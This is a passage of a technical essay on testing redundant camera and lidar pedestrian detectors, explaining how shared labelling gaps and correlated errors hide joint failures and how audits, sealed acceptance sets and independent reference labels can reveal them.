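The counts contain only the parties' answers, so better algebra would not help. The table would be the same if the 200 places had really been empty. Any method that uses only these counts must therefore give the same estimate in both situations and be wrong in one of them. The FDA has a similar reservation about statistical models that estimate accuracy without a reference standard. Different models can fit the data equally well but give very different estimates of sensitivity, so it recommends reporting results for a range of models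 and assumptions.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues look for signs of dependence in the solution itself. In any finite sample, the share of cases that contain a person is a ratio of two whole numbers, so if the formula gives an irrational square root, the classifiers cannot be independent in that sample. They call this a nearly perfect detector of dependence but acknowledge that it has limited practical use, because real classifiers are nearly always somewhat correlated in a sample and the test does not measure how much. It can also miss dependence when the classifiers are equally accurate and all their correlations are equal.

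The running example also passes this test. When the counts equal their expected values, the fraction in the formula is exactly 0.996, a ratio of whole numbers, even though all three parties err together 200 times.

With four classifiers, a tester can also form four different trios and compare their estimates. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that if all four trios give consistent estimates, the classifiers' errors are uncorrelated, and they explore the idea on three standard classification tasks. Suppose the company adds a radar detector that learned from the same labels, misses the same 200 people and otherwise errs independently. Every trio then gives 99.8%, so the estimates are consistent, but they are all wrong because of the shared misses.

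When Berk and colleagues set reliability targets for individual sensors, they do allow for dependence, through a correlation ρ between the sensors' errors. For two sensors that each miss an object with probability q, their model gives

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q).

In the running example, the term with ρ accounts for almost all of the true joint misses. A calculation from the votes alone would give a ρ of zero, as scoring against the company's labels did. Berk and colleagues suggest studying the dependence between different sensor technologies in future work.

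### Sampling the cases on which everyone agrees

Testers can look for the 200 cases by drawing a random sample from the 98,014 agreed cases and having people label it again through a separate process that does not repeat the errors of the original labels. Medical statisticians proposed the same fix for discrepant analysis. Hawkins and colleagues credit Meier with suggesting it in 1998, and they worked out how to calculate sensitivity and specificity from such a sample without assuming that the tests err independently.

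The necessary sample size depends on h, the share of agreed cases that are hidden joint failures. A random sample of n cases contains none of them with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the testers need

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − h),

which is close to 3/h when h is small. In the running example h is 200/98,014, or about 0.2%, so n is about 1,470. If the testers also review all 1,986 disputed cases, they look at about 3,460 cases instead of 100,000.

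On average, a sample of 1,470 contains three of the hidden failures. Each sampled case stands for about 67 agreed cases, so three finds imply about 200 hidden failures. Adding the 10 joint failures the test had already recorded gives an estimate of 210, which is the correct number. The estimate is rough, because a count of three is compatible with anything from about 40 to about 580 hidden failures at 95% confidence. To get within about 20% of the true number, the testers would need around 100 finds, which would mean reviewing about half the acceptance set. The sample of 1,470 is still enough to show that the recorded count of 10 is far too low, which gives the company good reason to stop and review its guideline.

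Testers can reduce the work by sampling some groups more heavily than others. In the invented data of Hawkins and colleagues, a laboratory retests 200 samples from each of the four combinations of results, 800 in all, and estimates the new test's sensitivity to within 1.4 percentage points. Comparing the new test directly with the perfect one would have taken about 1,450 samples to reach the same precision. The laboratory needs fewer because the two original tests had already sorted the samples into groups.

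Sorting matters more in a realistic acceptance set, because such a set also contains empty road. Suppose the company adds 900,000 cases in which nobody is present and all three parties are right. Hidden misses can only be among the agreed cases labelled "nobody", which now number 900,200, and the testers need to review about 13,500 of these to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200 misses. If they guess that people are most easily overlooked beside parked vehicles, and 45,000 of the cases are in such places, they need to review only about 670 of those for the same chance, provided that all 200 missed people are there.

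In Alonzo and Pepe's matching correction, testers divide the number of finds in each group by the fraction of that group they sampled. Since the guess about parked vehicles may be wrong, part of the sample should still come from everywhere else.

The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they notice only half of the people whom the original labels omit, the testers need twice as many cases for the same chance of a find. Reviewers may also report people who are not there. If a reviewer does this in one empty scene out of a thousand, a sample of 13,500 yields about 13 false finds alongside the three real ones, and the estimate comes out more than five times too high. A second reviewer can check 16 finds quickly. But checking only the finds has the same weakness as the other methods, because nobody looks again for people whom the first reviewer overlooked. Testers can measure how often a reviewer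 overlooks people by including cases with known answers.

Even if 1,470 reviews turn up no hidden failures, such failures could still make up 0.2% of the agreed cases, which is about 20 times the joint failure rate that the test recorded. This upper limit is inversely proportional to the number of reviews. Lowering it to one hidden failure in 10,000 agreed cases takes about 30,000 reviews without a find, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A random audit can therefore reveal a bad labelling rule that affects many people with relatively few reviews. To support a claim of one joint failure in a million, however, an audit needs about as many carefully labelled cases as a direct test of the pair, and the product rule had seemed to make that much labelling unnecessary.

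## Independent acceptance datasets

A company needs an acceptance set of new recordings to test how the finished channels behave on scenes that nobody used to build them, because an audit of old labels cannot show this. Even new recordings can make the pair look safer than it is if the camera team chose the routes or a detector was used to select which clips to save.

### What the set must be independent of

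The acceptance set must share nothing with the development data of either channel. A company that checks each detector only against its own training data can miss a leak. Suppose the camera team trained on a tenth of the acceptance cases and its detector has memorised them. The lidar team never used those cases, and its detector fails on them as often as on any others. Because a joint failure requires both detectors to miss, the measured joint failure rate still drops by about a tenth. The check for overlap must also cover tuning sets, debugging recordings and the data behind any pretrained network. It must compare whole drives instead of single images, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different files but show the same people, vehicles and light.

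An acceptance set recorded on the development routes has the same gaps as the development data, so it should be collected in different towns and seasons, at different hours and with different drivers. The sensors and their mounting positions should stay the same, because a car with a different lidar, or with the same lidar mounted elsewhere, is a different system. The choice of sites also determines the weather in the set. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll et al., 2017) points out that the probability of rain varies by region, so a test plan with the right mix of weather for one region may be wrong for another.

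Vehicles record far more than anyone can label, so some rule has to select the cases, and that rule must not depend on the channels. In the running example, saving only the moments when the two detectors disagree would capture the 1,976 people whom exactly one detector missed and none of the 210 whom both missed. The acceptance set would then contain no joint failures, however often both detectors failed together. Selecting moments at random, by time or distance, avoids this problem. Testers can include extra night scenes if they know by what factor they have oversampled them and correct for it afterwards.

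The people who tune the channels should not choose the acceptance cases or see them. A developer who knows that the acceptance route passes through a certain tunnel will sensibly check how well the detector works in tunnels. The car then gets better in that tunnel, and its result there is no longer much evidence of how it performs in places the developer did not know about.

Earlier rounds of testing can also compromise the independence of an acceptance dataset. Once developers have seen which cases a previous version failed on and corrected those failures, the cases are development data, even if they are still labelled as acceptance data.

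### Both channels on the same cases

A cautious company might go further and give each channel its own acceptance set, so that the two evaluations have nothing in common. It would then learn each channel's failure rate and almost nothing about the pair. If the camera detector misses a share a of the people in one set, and the lidar detector misses a share b in another, all that follows is

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b).

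If two channels each fail on 1% of cases, their joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%. The product rule gives 0.01%, but it assumes independent failures. At a joint rate of 1%, the second channel adds nothing. Both channels therefore have to run on the same acceptance cases to measure the joint rate. This doesn't introduce the extra dependence that comes from debugging both channels with one suite, provided nobody uses the results to make corrections.

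"The same case" means the same person at the same moment, recorded by both sensors. Testers also have to decide how long an error must last to count as a failure. Berk and colleagues note that driver-assistance systems typically react only to information that stays consistent over several measurement cycles, so an error in a single cycle rarely leads to dangerous behaviour. They define separate rates for at least one, two or three errors in a row. This choice affects how many joint failures are counted for a pair of detectors. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian in frames 1 to 6 and the lidar detector misses her in frames 5 to 10, both miss her only in frames 5 and 6. With cycles of 0.05 seconds, that overlap lasts a tenth of a second, and the company has to decide before anyone sees the results whether it counts as a failure.

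### How many cases

As in the audit calculation, testers who want 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p need roughly 3/p cases without a failure. To support a failure rate below 1% for one channel, they need 299 such cases. To support a rate below 0.01% for the pair, they need 29,956 cases without a joint failure.

A pair that just meets the limit almost never passes such a test. A pair whose joint failure rate is a third of the limit passes only 37% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. Testers can reduce the chance of rejecting a pair that is well within the limit by allowing one joint failure in about 47,000 cases or two in about 63,000.

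They have to choose between these plans in advance. Each plan alone would accept a pair exactly at the limit 5% of the time. If they start with 30,000 cases, extend to 47,000 after one failure, and extend again to 63,000 after a second, they would accept that pair more than 9% of the time. Berk and colleagues likewise warn that the amount of test driving has to be fixed beforehand, because choosing a stopping point along the way biases the estimate.

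All of these numbers are calculated on the assumption that test cases fail independently. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* lists the conditions for the closely related Poisson model, including that errors occur independently and that their expected number grows in proportion to the amount of testing. Errors in consecutive frames are not independent. Berk and colleagues explain that a poorly reflecting object, a gust of rain or a low sun affects several measurement cycles in a row, so one error makes the next more likely.

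Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for such clusters. If each encounter supplies m frames, and the failures in those frames have correlation r, then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With ten frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, 30,000 frames are worth about 3,300, enough to support a joint failure rate of roughly 0.09% instead of 0.01%. Testers would need some 273,000 frames. It's cheaper to take one frame, or one verdict, from each of 30,000 encounters.

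How far apart two frames must be to count as independent is a matter of judgment. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames less than one metre of driving apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera taking 30 frames a second covers ten metres in about 22 frames. But after ten metres the car is usually still on the same street in the same weather and light, so it is safer to treat each whole drive as the unit.

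The set also has to contain the right mix of conditions. In a hypothetical example from Berk and colleagues, the weather is sunny 65% of the time, rainy 15%, cloudy 15% and snowy 5%, and the test drive follows the same proportions. An acceptance set of 30,000 cases would then contain 1,500 in snow. If none of those is a joint failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate in snow is below 0.2%, which is 20 times the overall limit of 0.01%. At a rate of 0.2%, failures in snow alone would bring the overall rate to 0.01%. To make the same claim for snow as for all weather, a company needs 30,000 cases in snow.

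### How far from independent real channels are

If the channels were independent, about 370 failure-free cases per channel could replace the 30,000. The number is 370 rather than 299 because the claims for both channels must hold at once. Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks are close enough to independent for this shortcut to work.

The researchers trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset or photographs from CIFAR-10, a simpler task than finding pedestrians in a street. Within a pair, the training data, the architecture, and the method of setting the starting weights could each be the same or different, which gave eight combinations. The researchers trained each combination ten times.

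Only training data clearly affected error correlation. Pairs trained on the same data had error correlations of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on photographs, while pairs trained on separate halves of the data had about 0.58 and 0.65. Different architectures and starting weights barely changed these numbers. Training on separate halves also lowered average accuracy, from about 91% to 90% on letters and from 72% to 66% on photographs.

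Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to reduce the dependence by adding a training penalty when one network's output tended towards the other's wrong answers. A heavy penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation near 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. As a crude imitation of different sensors, they also trained five networks on three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25. At least one of the five networks was right in 97% of cases, compared with almost 100% if they had been independent. They caution that such toy results do not carry over directly to cameras and lidars.

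The earlier formula for the joint failure rate, p² + ρp(1 − p), also shows how much separate testing each channel would need to support a joint rate of 0.01%. Berk and colleagues show that when errors are rare, the correlation ρ is roughly the chance that one channel fails given that the other has.

| Correlation | Both fail, if each channel fails on 1% | Channel failure rate needed for a joint rate of 0.01% | Failure-free cases needed per channel |
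|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1% | 370 |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 0.62% | 590 |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 0.040% | 9,200 |
| 0.40 | 0.41% | 0.025% | 14,800 |
| 0.60 | 0.60% | 0.017% | 22,100 |

At a correlation of 0.40, two separate sets add up to about 29,600 cases, the same as one direct test of the pair. At 0.60 they add up to 44,200, more than the direct test requires. For the much stricter targets of automated driving, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even a correlation of 0.01 would limit the saving to about a hundredfold, compared with 28,700-fold for independent channels. They doubt that anyone will find correlations that low in practice.

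Gottschalk and colleagues also show that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly by counting joint failures. In the example with a joint limit of 0.01%, testers would have to show that the correlation is no more than about 0.01, which takes 27,000 to 38,000 paired cases, depending on the form of the statistical test.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on real sensor data for the same 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes and recorded which detectors found each one. The first three columns of figures below come from their counts, and the last two are calculated from them.

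| Objects | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss | Both miss, by the product rule | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Up to 10 m away | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

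Running the detectors on separate sets would have produced only the first two columns, which are consistent with any joint rate from zero to 39.8%. Distance explains some of the correlation, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but the correlation remains within every distance band. It is weakest close to the car, where detection is most urgent.

The miss rates are high partly because of the scoring. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the labelled box enough when seen from above, so for a pedestrian 0.7 metres across, a box 40 centimetres out of place was a miss. Safety engineers might consider such a detection good enough to brake for. The 187,544 objects also amount to far fewer independent cases, because they come from 6,019 frames, about 31 objects per frame. When Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict which detector would find an object, they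 split the data by scene so that near-identical moments would not fall on both sides of the split. The database also contains only labelled objects, so it omits any people the nuScenes annotators left out.

Language models show similar dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of benchmark results (13% would be expected by chance) and 60% of the time in another. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model to one question scattered independently around that model's average (correlations between −0.010 and +0.032). But from question to question, different models tended to be wrong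 in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the influence of outliers. Errors were therefore almost independent for a given question but strongly dependent overall, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The dependence between models could be measured only because all 15 had answered the same questions.

### What fresh test sets have shown

Researchers have rebuilt well-known test sets to find out whether years of tuning had made models look better than they are. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew the images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original.

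Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. If the error rates of two independent channels both rose by that factor, their joint failure rate would rise about eightfold.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy: chance, tuning against the old test sets, and a difference between the old and new images. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one percentage point either way, which was too little. If tuning were the cause, the later models should have lost the most accuracy because more tuning had gone into them, but they lost the least, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could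 recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to the way the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images by selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image fits its label, but their estimates were noisy because they used about ten annotators per image. Engstrom and colleagues explain the consequence with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If you flip every coin ten times and discard the fair coins that ever land tails, the two piles have identical results, but another ten flips would separate them.

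The candidate images came from the photo site Flickr and generally matched their labels less well than ImageNet's did, so a high score for a Flickr image was more likely to be due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 annotators per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. After a correction for this bias, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

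A company would have the same problem if it tried to make its acceptance set resemble its development set. For example, annotators might estimate how much of each pedestrian is visible, and testers might pick new cases until the proportions match those in the development set. The new cases will be systematically harder or easier than their estimates suggest, depending on the pool they came from. Fresh estimates by other annotators, made after the selection, would reveal the difference. Sampling the road at random avoids the matching, and the acceptance set has to represent the road anyway.

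Fresh cases revealed differences between conventional programs in the 2026 coding-agent experiment by Ron and colleagues. All 48 programs they accepted had perfect scores on the acceptance test. Over the following million cases, 27 of them never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times, or about once in a hundred cases.

Data from new places are a harder test, and the results of Cao and colleagues on such data are mildly encouraging. Their model predicted which of two detectors would find an object from its distance, size, class and similar features. After training on nuScenes alone, it reached 90% to 91% of a retrained model's score on KITTI and on Waymo's driving data, both recorded with different sensors. The general pattern of misses was therefore much the same, but the rates varied more. The share of pedestrians found only by the camera detector was 13.7% in nuScenes, 11.2% in KITTI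 and 14.8% in Waymo's data. A company can use a pattern found in other data to decide where to look for joint failures, but it still has to count them on its own roads with its own detectors.

### Custody and renewal

A custodian outside the development teams has to hold the acceptance set. Before the custodian opens it, the company freezes both channels, their thresholds, the scoring program and the pass mark. The custodian then runs the test, logs it, and reports as little as possible.

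One set can serve several attempts if the developers learn little from each result. Suppose the company may submit up to five versions of the pair, and the custodian reports only "pass" or "fail" and closes the set at the first pass. To keep the total risk of accepting a pair at the limit to 5%, the testers allow 1% for each attempt, which raises the requirement from 30,000 failure-free cases to about 46,000. This works because every answer before the last one is "fail", so the developers' next submission can depend on how many times they have failed but on nothing else about the set. The guarantee that Bertran and colleagues obtained by restricting feedback to AI research agents rests on a similar idea.

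The company will want to see the failures. A joint miss of a pedestrian is among the most useful results a test can produce, and refusing to examine one would be hard to justify. But once the developers have seen the failures, the set can no longer provide an independent test of the detectors they revise. Suppose a pair of detectors fails jointly on 0.05% of cases, five times the limit, or about 15 times in a set of 30,000. The developers retrain both detectors until they get those 15 cases right, without improving their performance on other cases. The pair now passes on the same set, but its chance of passing on a fresh set of 30,000 cases would be about three in ten million.

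Deleting the 15 cases from the set does not help, because the previous version already handled the other 29,985. After a fix, the company needs an entirely new set. The old one becomes part of the development data, where it is still useful for checking that the retrained detectors handle the cases that the previous version handled.

Sealed reserves make this manageable. The company could collect 150,000 cases at the outset, divide them at random into five sets, and open one per round. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one image costs between €0.775 and €22.50 at 2019 German wages, or €23,000 to €675,000 for a set of 30,000 images and up to €3.4 million for all five sets. The upper figures are for outlining everything in the image, which a test for pedestrians doesn't require. However, streets, vehicles and sensors change, so a set recorded three years ago may no longer represent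 current driving conditions.

Updating only one channel also calls for a new test of the pair, even if that channel improves. For example, retraining might halve the camera detector's miss rate from 1% to 0.5% but leave mostly hard cases among the remaining misses. If the chance that the lidar detector also misses an object the camera detector has missed rises from 1% to 4%, the joint failure rate doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%. Research has found that more accurate language models make more similar errors, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

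*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that separate channels reduce the testing needed after a software update. In its example, a camera subsystem and a radar-and-lidar subsystem each fail once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the paper multiplies the two failure rates to get one joint failure in 100 million hours. A company would have to demonstrate that rate directly for a single system, and start again after every software update. (The paper equates 100 million hours with driving two hours a day for 10,000 years, but it is closer to 137,000 years.) Separate channels reduce testing only if the subsystems fail independently. Otherwise the company has to test the pair together, and an update to either one restarts that test.

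### New recordings, old labelling rule

Suppose the company does all of this. A separate team records 30,000 randomly selected encounters in new towns, keeps them sealed, and runs both frozen detectors on every one. It then hires annotators and gives them the company's annotation guideline.

If people who are less than half visible are as common as before, the 30,000 include about 60 of them, and the test scores every failure to detect them as correct. If the developers have also cut each detector's misses on the labelled people to 0.1%, as in the earlier example, the pair has a 97% chance of passing, and the same chance on the next sealed set. Its true joint failure rate is 0.2%, 20 times the limit.

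Recht and colleagues reused the original labelling instructions so that their new scores would be comparable with the old ones. If an acceptance team does the same for consistency, any gap in those instructions will affect every acceptance set it uses.

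## Separately produced ground truth

To close a gap in its labelling guideline, the company needs reference labels from a process that does not have the same gap. Such processes range from cheap to very expensive, and the cheaper ones share more with the channels. They may use the same rules, earlier labels or suggestions from similar models, and they use at least the same recordings.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reserves "ground truth" for a perfect description of the world. Anything that people or instruments produce is a reference, which only has to be closer to the truth than the system under test. That standard is too low for testing a pair of channels. A reference that is wrong in one case in a thousand is far more accurate than either detector in the running example, but it is useless for counting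 joint failures if both detectors are wrong in those same cases.

### The same guideline, applied again

The smallest step is to have other people label the same recordings by the same rules. The company can take a majority vote or ask the annotators to discuss every conflict until they agree (adjudication). If three annotators each overlook 0.2% of people at random, the majority would overlook only about one in 80,000. This removes most mistakes caused by fatigue, but the company pays for every label three times. Extra annotators do not help with the 200 half-hidden people in the running example, because all three will follow the same guideline.

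The best-documented comparison of voting with adjudication comes from medicine. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale using photographs of the back of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade about 1,800 photographs separately and then discuss every one on which their grades differed. Judged by the final consensus, each specialist had initially found 74% to 82% of the cases that were moderate or worse, and a majority vote among the three found 88.1%. The vote missed 25 of 210 cases, 22 of which it graded "no retinopathy".

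The researchers then scored the same models against both references. The scores below show how accurately the models detected moderate or worse disease, on the same scale as the earlier cancer screening tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Scored against the majority vote | Scored against the adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 299-pixel images | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model, 779-pixel images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
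| Improved model, 779-pixel images | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The two weaker models look better against the vote than against the consensus. Results for mild disease suggest why. Sharper images raised the score for mild disease from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 1% against the vote. An early sign of the disease is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which may fill one pixel or less in a 299-pixel image and about seven in a 779-pixel one. Missed microaneurysms were also the most common reason that a vote among three ophthalmologists differed from the consensus. A model that can't resolve a microaneurysm the voters also missed is marked correct when tested against the vote.

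The specialists did not re-examine photographs that all three had graded the same, so the consensus still contains any mistake that all three made. The improved model's equal scores are also somewhat suspect, because the researchers had tuned it on 3,737 other photographs adjudicated under the same protocol.

During adjudication, the specialists corrected slips and, in effect, rewrote the guideline. They had begun with different ideas of where one grade ends and the next begins, and Krause and colleagues report that many conflicts disappeared once the specialists agreed on more precise definitions.

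### A guideline written from the hazard

A guideline for acceptance testing can start from the harm rather than, as the company's did, from what annotators can draw consistently. A car may hit anyone who is on the road or could be there within a few seconds. Annotators would then mark every such person, including those who are barely visible, sitting, lying down or in a crowd, and would label uncertain cases as doubtful. They wouldn't need to agree on where the hidden part of a body ends, because a point on the image is enough to check whether a detector reported someone there.

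Annotators can also use later frames. The woman between the vans is hard to see in one frame, but a second later she is standing in the road, and an annotator can trace her back to the moment when only her head and shoulder were visible. People who turn back behind the van will still go unlabelled unless enough of them is visible for someone to notice.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs, shows how much labels depend on the question put to annotators. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the original annotators only confirmed or rejected one proposed label per image, so the paper's own annotators chose from several candidates and labelled each distinct object. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) give the example of images labelled "desktop computer", which usually also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of them ImageNet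 classes. A model that picked one of the valid answers at random would match the recorded label about 30% of the time. Two strong models matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which of several correct answers the original procedure tended to record.

Rewriting labelling guidelines takes longer than it might seem. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The researchers expected that earlier studies of ImageNet's faults would let them fix the guidelines in advance, but they had to revise them. At first they asked for every visible object. Annotators then found objects a few dozen pixels across that nobody could recognise without zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers narrowed the rule to objects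 that stand out on first viewing.

That rule is sensible for a benchmark but bad for a car, because people easily overlook a head between two vans at first glance. A safety guideline has to compensate for uneven searching, for example by having several people search each scene. Other questions from the ImageNet project also apply to pedestrian labelling. ImageNet annotators had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and a pedestrian guideline has to cover the man on a bus advertisement and the reflection in a shop window. Volkov and colleagues keep such objects and tag them, so that an analyst can later include or exclude them.

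The choice of labelling rule makes a large difference. Five efforts to relabel ImageNet's validation images put the share with more than one valid label between 11.0% and 33.3%. Some of the spread comes from coverage, since one project relabelled 40% of the images and another 20%, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset (2024)*. But Volkov and colleagues attribute their figure, the highest, to their original instruction to label everything. They also used one shared table of class definitions, and warn that a wrong definition would affect every image of that class. A guideline based on the hazard can also have gaps, but they need not be the same as those in the training labels.

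### Annotators who see neither old labels nor model outputs

Annotators following a new guideline can still repeat old mistakes if they start from the old labels or a model's suggestions. All the relabelled benchmarks carry some of this risk because finding objects from scratch is expensive.

Beyer and colleagues took their candidate labels from the original label and the predictions of six models. On 256 images that five experts had labelled, the candidates included 97.1% of the experts' labels, so raters could not have chosen the other 3%. If every model agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. This left 24,889 of the 50,000 images to rate, which still took some 190,000 judgements. If a company used the same shortcut with its two detectors as the models, it would keep all 200 wrong labels.

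Among the weaker half of the models tested, each additional point of accuracy on the old labels came with about 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of the later progress came from models getting better at reproducing the old labels.

Volkov and colleagues had people look at every image, but showed them boxes from one model and the top 20 guesses of another. They found about 12% of the old labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no ImageNet object. The table gives the range of scores for the ten models they tested. The last column is calculated from their results for the 4,150 images that contain an ImageNet object but had a wrong old label.

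| Kind of model | Accuracy on old labels | Accuracy on new labels | Accuracy on images with a wrong old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised models (4) | 86.5–91.3% | 87.7–91.4% | 34–35% |
| Models trained on images with captions (3) | 84.9–86.7% | 87.9–89.0% | 40–41% |
| Multimodal language models (3) | 69.5–72.5% | 74.9–77.6% | 44–45% |

On the images with wrong old labels, the order of the three groups is reversed. EVA-02, which scored highest on the old labels, matched 43,943 of them. At most 42,571 of these matches can come from images whose old label was valid. EVA-02 therefore gave the wrong old label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images that had one, about a third, and the old test counted those answers as correct.

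Some increase in accuracy was inevitable because an image can have two valid labels in the new reference, and a model gets credit for either. The language models' gains of five to six points may also be partly due to the annotation aids. In a checking phase that was still under way, annotators saw the predictions of other multimodal language models, and the researchers concede that such hints may influence annotators.

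In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) refined the object outlines in the COCO photographs and added missing objects, which raised the number of labelled objects in the validation set from 36,781 to 40,689. All fifty detectors they tested scored higher on the new reference, although they had been trained on the old labels. The best gained 7.7 points. The ranking also changed, with detectors that outline objects directly overtaking those that first draw a box and then fill it in. The researchers attribute this to the sharper outlines of the first type, which the coarse old labels had penalised.

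A model, SAM, redrew the outlines in the new COCO reference, and the missing objects that were added came partly from another dataset and partly from detectors trained on that dataset. The researchers accepted 1,056 of the about 2,500 confident detections they inspected. Any object that all these sources overlooked is still missing. The new reference is therefore good for comparing outlines but weaker for counting objects that nobody found.

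Banning models from labeling altogether would leave some human mistakes uncorrected. When Volkov and colleagues took difficult images on which GPT-4o had contradicted their trained annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer in about half the cases. A company can get most of the benefits of both approaches by splitting the work between two teams. The first labels the recordings without seeing old labels or model outputs, and saves the result. The second then checks suggestions from models unrelated to either channel, and records which labels it added. Neither team uses the outputs of the two channels. The FDA asks for the same separation in medical studies, where the reference standard must be determined without regard to the test under evaluation. Ideally, experts should settle a newly constructed standard before anyone collects a specimen.

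### Measurements from outside the car

Even blind annotators can label only what the recordings contain. If the woman had been completely hidden behind the van, neither the camera nor the lidar would have recorded her. A mistake in where the sensors are mounted would also affect the labels. Adding better sensors to the same car is of limited help because automated vehicles often already carry the best ones available, as Hoss and colleagues note, and an additional sensor on the roof has much the same view as the others.

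One alternative is to stage the scene with a person who carries a satellite receiver, a correction signal and a motion sensor. Together these give the person's position to within a few centimetres, whether or not any sensor on the car detected them. The receiver works poorly near buildings and trees, and a pedestrian who wears it as a backpack looks different to the car's sensors. More importantly, the method covers only people who have agreed to carry a receiver. A few dozen staged encounters would be enough to discover that both detectors miss nearly everyone who is half hidden, but not to estimate how often such encounters happen on the road.

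A camera drone can record all the road users below it. *Using Drones as Reference Sensors for Neural-Networks-Based Modeling of Automotive Perception Errors (2020)* describes a drone that hovered over an intersection for eight hours while a lidar-based system recorded the same traffic. Software extracted vehicle tracks from the drone video, and the researchers used them to model the lidar system's errors in quantities such as position and speed. The model covers only vehicles that both the drone and the lidar system found, so it does not describe missed objects, the failures that matter most here.

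Błachut, Wąsala and colleagues (2022), in *Automotive Perception System Evaluation with Reference Data from a UAV's Camera*, flew a 4K camera on a drone above a test track to produce reference data with less need for extra sensors and manual labelling. *Accuracy Characterization of the Vehicle State Estimation from Aerial Imagery* (2020) compares positions estimated from drone images with those from high-grade reference sensors, identifies the largest sources of error and presents ways to reduce them. No published study yet seems to have used a drone reference to count the people whom two on-board detectors both missed.

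Sensors on lamp posts and buildings can watch one place for months. *CoInfra (2025)* describes a case in which a light pole and signs hid a pedestrian from an automated shuttle, but elevated roadside sensors detected the pedestrian. In its most demanding roundabout scenarios, the vehicle alone scored 33% to 46% on a measure of how completely it observed the safety-critical frames, compared with 86% to 100% when the roadside sensors were added. The system was built to help vehicles during normal driving. A company that used it that way could no longer use it as a separate reference, because it would then be a third channel.

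An outside view also has blind spots, such as people hidden from a drone by treetops and bridges. If the drone's clock is off by a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h appears 1.4 metres out of place, and a matching program may treat it as a different car. Roadside systems vary widely in quality, as *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles (2024)* found in a field test of three off-the-shelf products. Hoss and colleagues add that rare errors in an automatic reference, harmless in a small trial, will turn up in a test long enough to support a safety claim. People can catch many of these errors by checking the object list against the overhead video.

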